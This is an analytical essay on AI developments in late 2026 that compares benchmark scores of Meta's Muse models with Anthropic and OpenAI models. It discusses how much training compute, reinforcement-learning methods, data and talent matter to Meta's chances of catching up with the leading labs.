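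Scores on the Artificial Analysis index are comparable only within one version, and the versions change quickly. On 2 September, Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 at its highest setting, third behind Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). Artificial Analysis' home page, *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, shows new versions of the index on 4 and 7 September, the second of which replaced one test and made another harder. Muse Wonder Full's score of 56 in October therefore does not mean that it is weaker than Muse Spark 1.3.

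A further drop in November calls for the same caution. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gives the basic Muse Wonder a score of 44. The firm had probably changed its tests again by then, since its methods page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, now lists an earlier version of one coding test as retired and uses a newer one.

Muse Ember, the small model Meta released that day, scored 36, only 8 points below Muse Wonder, at about a fiftieth of the cost per task. The two models tied on one test of office automation. Ember's main weakness was factual knowledge, the kind of ability that usually declines most when a model is small.

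Anthropic and OpenAI also released new models in November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The best available comparison of the two uses a different scale, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic runs its own version internally. The Chinese AI news site 机器之心 published the scores in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026): 179.4 for Fable 5.2, 177.4 for Opus 5.5 and 176.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal setup and OpenAI's in the public one, so the gap between the two companies may be smaller than it looks, or may not exist.

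Anthropic's comparison covers only its own models and OpenAI's, so Meta has to be compared with them through Opus 5.5. In October, Meta's Muse Wonder Full was slightly behind Opus 5.5 on a different index. By November, Anthropic had a public model 2 points above Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's own scale. That is about a month of progress, since Anthropic's public models gained 9.5 points on this scale between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November, or nearly 2 points a month. Meta was therefore probably a few months behind the best public models at the end of the year.

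The gap to the best private models is larger. In November, Anthropic had an internal model that scored 186.3, almost 7 points above Fable 5.2. At the same pace, those points add three to four months to the gap. Meta may also have stronger unreleased models.

### Anthropic's evidence that a frontier run can be small

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's scores on 4 December and said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP, and many took far less. Prometheus at its August size could do about twelve runs of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Muse Wonder may well have used more compute than Claude models that beat it.

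Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better methods. 机器之心 reports a stronger claim from the same article, that a developer could stay at the frontier in future without any single run exceeding 10^26 FLOP, even if it did not limit the speed of its research.

Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN that the statement covers only "most" of the Claude models, so the strongest ones could have used more than 10^26. He thinks the Mythos and Fable models probably did, and perhaps Opus 5.5 too. If so, the models below 10^26 would mainly be the earlier Opus versions and the smaller Claudes, which would make the statement less surprising.

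The comparison also depends on what counts as one model's training. Nesov suspects that Anthropic trained some Opus models partly on the output of the larger Mythos, and that labs often continue training an old model instead of starting again. A model made this way can be cheap to train and still depend on an expensive one, as Maverick depended on Behemoth. Anthropic has said that its figures include RL, but not whether they include a share of the teacher model's training.

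Anthropic also has an interest in how people understand the figure. Since June it has asked lawmakers to lower the compute threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP, and its argument is stronger if leading models are trained with less than 10^26. That is no reason to doubt the figure, since the company would gain little by inventing it. Muse Spark Open, which Meta describes as the most capable American open-weight model, could also fall below 10^26 FLOP and therefore outside California's definition of a frontier model.

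The published loss curves provide evidence that doesn't depend on Anthropic's account of its own compute. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a pretraining loss of 0.876, clearly better than o3's 0.902. Yet o3, which had much more RL, scored 149 on Anthropic's version of the index, while GPT-4.5 scored 137. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had the same loss, 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. A stronger base model was neither necessary nor sufficient for these gains.

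Compute still matters, because RL uses a great deal of it. But RL also needs suitable tasks and reliable ways to grade them, and adding chips doesn't provide either.

### Whether compute, data and talent will let Meta catch up

In July, Kan and colleagues argued that a frontier model takes data, talent and compute, and that Meta was the only large technology company or new lab on course to be world class in all three. In judging Muse Spark, they gave more weight to how fast MSL was improving than to the model's position in April.

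Their most distinctive argument is about data. RL tasks work best when they resemble real office work, but specialist companies struggle to find recordings of it. Meta began recording its own employees' screens, keyboards and mouse movements, which gives it examples from engineering, finance, law and advertising within one company. Mercor, one of the largest suppliers of such data, logged 2.5 million hours of expert work in the second quarter of 2026, equal to about 4,800 people working full-time. Meta has 3,000 engineers making RL tasks, more than half that number.

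Employees objected to the recordings, and Meta strengthened the privacy protections and let people pause the tracker for half an hour at a time. Kan and colleagues consider these minor concessions.

On talent, they list researchers who came from OpenAI and from Thinking Machines, a startup founded by former OpenAI staff. But paying to hire people quickly doesn't ensure that they will work well together. Of three people Meta hired from OpenAI's computing team in April, one had left by July because of the culture in Meta's infrastructure group.

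Their forecasts have held up well so far. They thought it very possible that MSL would overtake Google within six months, and on the Artificial Analysis index MSL did so in less than two. They did not expect Meta to match Anthropic or OpenAI before the end of 2026, even if things went well. Muse Wonder Full beat GPT-6 Astra on that index in October, although OpenAI released a stronger model a few weeks later.

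Most of Meta's rapid improvement probably came from better methods and more RL tasks rather than more compute. Epoch AI's count for Prometheus did not change between January and August. Over those months Meta went from a model that trailed open-weight rivals to Muse Spark 1.1, which Kan and colleagues rated as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 in general agent work. It then reached third place with Muse Spark 1.3 at the start of September. Compute may still have contributed, because Meta may have added chips elsewhere and had more months to use the ones it had.

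The size of Muse Spark supports the same conclusion. If version 1.3 is about as large as the open version 1.2, Meta reached third place with a model that took less than about 5 × 10^25 FLOP to pretrain, no more than it had planned for Behemoth. Behemoth had about 23 times the pretraining compute of Maverick, yet Meta never considered it worth releasing. Meta therefore produced a failure in 2025 and a leading model in 2026 with similar amounts of compute in the final run.

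Meta has published one result on the other side. Its engineers compared Muse Spark 1.3 with Muse Wonder Full on tasks they had targeted in the later phases of training and on tasks they hadn't. When the two models scored the same on the targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the others, which Meta attributes to its larger base model. Standard benchmarks would tend to miss this difference because labs train on similar tasks, but it matters a great deal for an assistant that has to handle whatever people ask.

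The comparison involves only two models and task sets that Meta chose, and the newer model probably had better data as well as more compute. But it fits many researchers' view that RL teaches particular skills, while a larger base model makes those skills carry over to new situations. If that view is right, Meta could match the leaders' benchmark scores with small models and still need large runs to make its models as useful in practice as the leaders' models.

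Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Better methods come from experiments, and experiments need chips. On this view, a gigawatt cluster is valuable mainly because researchers can try many ideas at once, and each idea that works makes the next final run cheaper. Compute per researcher, which Zuckerberg stressed in 2025, would then matter more than the size of the largest run.

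This weakens the claim that methods are the constraint and compute is not. A lab with few chips would find good methods more slowly. But the benefit of having more chips depends on whether researchers choose good experiments and learn from the results, and Meta failed at that during the Llama 4 period despite having plenty of chips. For the models released so far, methods and data seem to have limited Meta more than compute has, though compute helps Meta improve both.

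The balance could shift in 2027. After Anthropic's statement, Nesov lowered a forecast for the first large pretraining run of the next generation from 6 × 10^27 FLOP at 8-bit precision to about 1.5 × 10^27 at 16-bit. Anthropic has said it will delay its next such run by at least six weeks to work on safety, which gives Meta a little more time. At its scheduled November size, Prometheus could match a run of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP only by using nearly 90 percent of its capacity for 100 days. Hyperion's first phase could do it with about a sixth of its capacity.
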